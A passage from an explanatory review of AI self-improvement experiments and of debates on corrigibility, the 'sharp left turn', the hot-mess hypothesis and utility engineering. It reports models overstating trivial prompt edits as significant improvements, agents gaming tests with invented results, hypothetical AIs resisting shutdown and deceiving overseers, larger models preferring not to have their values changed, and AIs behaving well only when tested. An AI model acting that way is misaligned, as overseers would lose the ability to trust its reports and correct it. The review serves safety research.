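| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models had approved all of these changes, but the new prompt won only 18 of 76 comparisons. GPT-4o's results come partly from a run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, in which the model kept describing its edits as significant improvements while mostly replacing one adjective with another. GPT-5.1's prompts became longer and its answers more verbose, and the judge often preferred the older, more concise answers. GPT-5.1's decline is uncertain, because two equally good prompts would produce a split at least as uneven as its 8 to 3 about 23% of the time.

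The models' confidence was seldom justified. None of their 631 notes on these changes mentioned that a result might be due to chance, even though the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time. The two Claude models were more selective, rejecting about 70% of their drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o, and they stopped on their own in every run. But most of their improvements came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no detectable difference.

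The model itself was the judge in this test, so the test shows whether a model can see a difference in its own answers, not whether an outside expert would. Stroganov also discloses that Claude helped to write the paper. Even so, a self-improving agent has a problem if it doesn't reach the same judgement when it looks again. The argument for goal stability depends on an agent being able to predict the effects of a change, and these models often couldn't identify them even after the change was made.

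### Safeguards and automated safety research

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to stop drift by measuring it in every round. Their system combines changes in meaning (weighted 38%), the statistical pattern of the output (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%) into one index. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, had up to 20 rounds on each of 189 tasks. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, if a round broke all the rules for the task, or if the model seemed likely to undo earlier gains.

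The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming tasks and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, with no rule violations. On questions that tested truthfulness it rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. Average drift stayed below the limit in all three areas. But the process was designed to stop if drift exceeded that limit, and these results come from runs with the safeguards switched on, so they don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The index alone also doesn't show whether an answer got worse or better. The paper gives two convergence rates for the same 173 tasks, 27.5% and 91.5%, but only the second matches the count.

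The permission experiments are better evidence for safeguards because they compare systems that have safeguards with systems that don't. In a 12-round study, the systems that ran every test from the start finished with fully correct programs, as did those that returned to an earlier program when the current one failed. These systems still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the tests, so safety in this setting did not require giving up most of the improvement.

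AI systems can also work on safety directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or compliance with prompts meant to bypass safeguards. Their methods significantly reduced all ten faults they targeted. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations that probed for bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Opus 4.8 to score close to the released version on these faults. Published training methods for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as many examples in their alignment stages.

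Selecting for a high score can therefore strengthen safe behaviour as well as weaken it, if the score measures that behaviour. But the agents tried to fix and measured only those ten faults, which people had already described well enough to test for. An overseer of a self-improving AI also has to worry about faults nobody has described yet, and about agents that find a way to pass the test without fixing the fault, as in the experiment with invented test results.

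### What stayed fixed

Each of these experiments let a system change some parts of itself while others stayed the same.

| Experiment | What could change | What stayed fixed | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model's weights and the selection procedure | 150 rounds |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools or workflow | The method of learning | 200 training steps |
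| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Small permission programs | The editing models | 100 rounds |
| Stroganov | The system prompt | The model's weights | 101 rounds |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Apparently the answers to each task | The model and the stopping rules | 20 rounds |

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved part of its own improvement procedure, because the agents it evolved wrote later changes. But its rules for choosing which agents to keep and which to modify next stayed fixed. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety limits hold and people can still intervene. It is unclear whether letting a system revise more of the procedure would make it safer or more dangerous. A system that could rewrite its own tests might add safety checks that its designers forgot or remove checks that blocked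 its preferred changes.

The runs also cover little of what people fear from self-improvement, since editing a prompt a hundred times doesn't produce a hundred generations of increasingly intelligent minds. Several of the models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones might refuse more reliably or find subtler ways to raise a score. Short runs can be misleading even about the systems they test. The customer-service agent would have looked stable if its simulation had ended after 50 rounds.

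The most reassuring result about long runs concerns what models wrote about their values, while the most worrying results concern what agents did. These results are compatible because an agent can keep the word "honesty" in its instructions while its notes and tools lead it to act differently. Stroganov proposes running standard safety tests on prompts from early and late rounds to see whether the models' behaviour was as stable as the words they used to describe their values.

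## Do more capable AI systems become harder to predict and steer?

A newer model might keep its safe habits through self-modification better than the models in these experiments did, or it might only be better at hiding its lapses. Researchers disagree about which to expect. Some think more capable AIs are easier to steer because they understand what people want and can help people correct them. Others expect an AI's abilities, but not its trained limits, to carry over to new situations, so that steering fails when it matters most.

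### Corrigibility as a basin

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an agent corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control. He considers an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It switches off when she presses the off button because it predicts that she wants it to. The usual argument that agents will protect their goals from change doesn't apply to it, because she also has preferences about whether it protects its goals, and it acts on those too.

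Christiano expects this to get easier with intelligence. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't want their AI to lie to them, and a smarter agent will predict its overseer better. He also thinks it is much easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a misleading plan.

His second argument is about successors. An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted idea of what people want, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Christiano concludes that designers have to land somewhere in a broad basin, from which the system will move towards what people want, rather than hit a narrow target exactly.

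Suppose we could measure an AI's error about what its overseer wants. While the error is below 10, each version halves it before building the next version, and the building process adds 1. If the first AI has an error of 8, its successors have errors of 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and the error eventually settles at about 2. Above 10, the AI no longer helps with correction, and the error grows by 1 with each version. In this example, small mistakes do no lasting harm, but once the error has settled, a single jump of more than 8 pushes it above 10, and it keeps growing from there.

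Christiano doesn't extend this optimism to an agent that shares people's long-term values and accepts correction only because it serves those values. If the agent's values differ even slightly from its overseer's, the two can become adversaries, and the agent will stop accepting correction.

The weak point in the argument is how an AI becomes corrigible enough to enter the basin. Predicting an overseer well is as useful to an AI that wants to deceive her as to one that wants to help her. Nobody can measure corrigibility directly, so in training she can reward only behaviour that looks corrigible to her. Christiano accepts that an AI that has learned to be corrigible may fail in situations unlike its training. He suggests that the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the AI fail and training it on them.

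Christiano also discusses Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle once it becomes more intelligent and do something extreme. He replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it examines and reinterprets. That may be true of some designs, but it is a guess about what training produces.

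The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic still. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that their essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose and Pope argue that people have far better tools for shaping an AI than for shaping one another. A parent can only reward or punish what a child does, whereas a training program can calculate how each of a network's weights affects its score and adjust them all. They also think human values are easy to learn, so an AI will acquire them before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation.

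*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having an AI's weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. This partly misses the point, because the training program can adjust the weights even if nobody understands them. But someone still has to decide which behaviour should get a high score, and that gets harder when the AI knows more than its overseer. One reader of Byrnes's post finds it unclear whether Belrose and Pope are talking about AIs much smarter than the smartest humans.

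### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that at some point an AI will begin to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the sharp left turn and predicts that the AI's alignment will fail to carry over with its capabilities. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Whatever it trains on, it is drawn towards general competence.
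2. These lessons leave open what the AI is trying to achieve. Nothing comparable draws its goals towards the ones its designers had in mind.
3. Some of what it learns also conflicts with its limits. For almost any goal, for example, it helps to avoid being switched off.
4. So when the AI becomes generally competent, it keeps its skills and loses its limits.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to leave a game when certain characters tell it to, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. It answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes more capable in areas far outside its training, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

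A sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Soares accepts that self-improvement could cause one, but notes that humans overtook every other animal without being able to redesign their brains. His argument requires only intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

On this view, an AI's good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards, which is the main difficulty for an outsider. Soares says in advance that an AI's skill at moral questions won't reassure him, and he concedes that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs passing certain levels of ability without the turn. But he hasn't specified those levels and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so the prediction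 is hard to test.

Line 2 is stronger than it may look. Everyone who wants to count correctly has to use the same arithmetic, but arithmetic doesn't determine what they count. This isn't enough to establish line 4, because an AI's goals may stay where training put them if nothing causes them to change. Line 3 is supposed to provide that cause, and it is strongest if the AI already has some goal that its limits obstruct. An AI that wanted to be correctable, as in Christiano's basin, would have no reason to use its new abilities to resist correction.

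### Natural selection as evidence

Soares supports his prediction with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more copies of an animal's genes. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment this was a good way to pass on their genes. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

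Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on almost nothing except their genes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, transmitting even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned would make culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

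Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model and comparatively little on searching for better training methods, so there is no comparably large body of discarded learning that an AI could suddenly start to keep.

Pope also rejects the comparison with condoms. An AI that misbehaves after release is one trained system facing new inputs, whereas a modern human's brain has been learning in the modern world since birth. In machine-learning terms, our ancestors and we are separate training runs on different data, so the difference between us is weak evidence of how a single trained system will behave in a new environment.

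Quintin Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, and drew several replies. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant. A reader of Pope's essay points out that human capabilities seem to have jumped at least twice. Agricultural societies rapidly became far more capable than other human groups, although all these groups already had culture.

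Pope's account of culture is convincing within its scope, and it removes the best historical reason to expect a sudden jump. But it does little to weaken lines 1 to 3 of Soares's argument, because they concern what general competence involves and would hold even if AI improved gradually.

Pope also names two other ways AI could progress rapidly: AIs could contribute to AI research, and they could seek out or refine their own training data. He is fairly relaxed about the first. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability and expects no catastrophic interference between any of the 88 pairs, though he wants researchers to measure it. The second worries him more, because a model gets its values mainly from its data, and repeated rounds of refinement could shift those values away from ones people find acceptable. Still, he thinks the risk is manageable, since training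 a model to do something in one situation mostly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

The experiments on self-modification provide mixed evidence. The models that Shao and colleagues trained on their own coding attempts became less safe, which is the kind of second-order effect Pope was unsure about. But the decline was gradual, whereas Soares predicts a much more abrupt one.

### The hot mess hypothesis

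Soares's competent but unruly AI and Deep Blue, in the example of Vingean uncertainty, both pursue a goal consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubts that intelligent systems behave this way. People are the most intelligent animals, and they routinely undermine their own plans. His hot mess hypothesis (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single fixed goal explains their behaviour less well.

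He tested this by asking scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities between them, including animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein surveyed only eleven friends and colleagues, and he calls the survey a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. He adds that people may not understand what clever creatures are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so only because we understand fewer of its actions.

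A less coherent agent can also be more dangerous if its total ability is much greater. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. An agent that applies 90% of its 10 units of ability to its goal has an effective ability of 9, while an agent that applies half of its 100 units has an effective ability of 50.

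### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 100 and a model always says 110, its squared error is 100, and all of it comes from bias. If it says 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the squared error is again 100, but all of it comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this decomposition of error for probabilities.

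Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails the same way, and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. The idea is that an AI with the wrong goal would fail consistently, while an incoherent one (a "hot mess") would fail differently each time.

The clearest finding is that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. This held for science questions, software faults and questions about safety, in models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. The pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests that it does not arise only because long tasks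 are usually harder. The longer attempts were about as accurate but markedly less consistent in their errors.

The results for size are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend is noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster with size than variance did, as if the networks learned where to go before learning to get there reliably.

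A model can therefore become much more reliable and more "incoherent" at the same time. Take two invented models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The large model scatters less than the small one. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen even more.

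*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from the forum LessWrong, objects mainly to how the paper measures incoherence. A superintelligence with tiny errors, nearly all of them random, would count as extremely incoherent, but it could still threaten anyone whose interests conflicted with its goal. A rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that small models are biased because they lack ability, not because they have the wrong goal, and that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

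In a comment written on their behalf, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The narrower term "error-incoherence" is an improvement, but Hägele and colleagues still conclude that advanced AIs will probably fail more like industrial accidents than like agents pursuing a wrong goal. Anthropic's published summary gives the example, quoted in the critique, of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

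They argue partly from theory that systems that optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all those that could produce text or actions, and should therefore be hard to make. The critique responds, in a passage it credits to Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. This seems right. Developers are working hard to make AIs that stay on course through long tasks, and rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence of what that work will produce.

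Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which their conclusion would fail. If designers reward the wrong thing, a model's variance and its departures from its training objective may both shrink as it improves, but the mistake in the objective will remain. Its errors would then become more systematic as it became more capable. The experiments could not show this because their tasks had clear right answers. They also could not detect an AI that hides a bad goal during tests, because such an AI would make few errors.

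### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherence in what models say they prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each comparison with the options in the opposite order, to allow for models that favour whichever comes first. They then examined three features of the answers:

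- **Completeness** is whether a model has a definite preference between most pairs. Larger models were more decisive.
- **Transitivity** is whether the preferences avoid cycles, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. For the largest models the figure was below 1%.
- **Fit to a utility function** is whether one set of scores for all 500 outcomes predicts the model's choices. The fit improved with size.

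The scores allow for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* scores 1 point higher on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

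These preferences partly matched the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

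Choosing "A" or "B" has no consequences for a model, so these results don't establish that it would act on its preferences when its choices had real consequences. The results do make it harder to dismiss the preferences as noise, since random answers wouldn't fit a single ranking of 500 outcomes.

The three studies seem to disagree about whether capability brings coherence, but they measure different things.

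| Study | What counts as coherent | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | Behaviour that raters think one fixed goal explains | Less coherent |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors that are the same on every attempt | More coherent on easy questions, about the same or less on hard ones |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices that fit a single ranking of outcomes | More coherent |

Mazeika's and Hägele's findings are compatible, since a more capable AI could have both more definite preferences and more erratic failures. A chess player, for example, can want to win every game and still blunder unpredictably in long ones. Her preferences would score well on Mazeika's measure even though her errors would score badly on Hägele's. The two groups conflict only in the warnings they draw. Hägele's group thinks consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely than many people fear, while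 Mazeika's group thinks models are already acquiring the values that would make it possible.

An overseer needs different tests for random and consistent failures. If an AI fails at random in 1% of its tasks, she will see about ten failures in 1,000 trials and can plan for them, even though she can't predict which task will fail next. She can also average several answers, which Hägele and colleagues found reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging isn't possible, though, when the AI takes an action that she can't undo. If an AI fails consistently, but only in circumstances that her trials never include, she will learn nothing about that failure from 1,000 successes.

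### Trends as predictions

The overall ability of the next generation of models has been easier to predict than its failures. Scores on Epoch AI's index, for example, have risen fairly steadily. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI could reliably predict some aspects of its performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Pope cites this as evidence against hidden jumps.

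Such forecasts rely on scaling laws. As a model gets larger, its average error in predicting the next piece of text tends to fall as a power of its size:

error ∝ *N*^(−*α*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *α* is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *α* were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 21% lower error.

But a smooth curve for one measure can hide a change in another. In the experiment with networks that imitated an optimising program, the error in predicting the next symbol followed a clear power law, while the errors in where the networks ended up shifted from mostly bias towards mostly variance. Someone who extrapolated only the power law would have predicted how much the networks would improve at their training task, but not that they were starting to fail in a different way.

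Forecasts also depend on the measure. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, varied widely with the method of analysis.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. If this continues, an overseer could learn a good deal about a new model's preferences before anyone trains it, by studying existing models. But the similarity would also make a chain of AI overseers less safe, because they would be more likely to share faults.

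### Willingness and steerability

Larger models also have a stronger preference against having their values changed, according to Mazeika and colleagues. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank these futures against other outcomes. A reversal is severe if the model currently has a strong preference between the two outcomes. Larger models had a stronger preference against severe reversals, as the argument for goal stability predicts. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models actively resist change.

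A model that would rather keep its values may still change as easily as any other, because training doesn't require its consent. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The training that Anthropic's automated researchers designed to reduce known faults also worked on larger models.

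These results support Christiano, Belrose and Pope, at least for faults that people can describe and test for. Soares would reply that the results all come from before the turn. The models had little opportunity to interfere with their own training, and perhaps little understanding of what it would do to them. A model's attitude to being changed matters once the model can act on it, for example by behaving well only while it believes someone is testing it.

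This may be where the two positions differ. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, also presents the case that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has. If people supervise an AI as it learns, they can correct it each time its abilities extend to a new area. If it learns and acts by itself for long periods, its limits have to hold in situations that nobody has checked. A self-improving intelligence moves towards this greater autonomy whenever it takes over a decision about its own training that people used to make.
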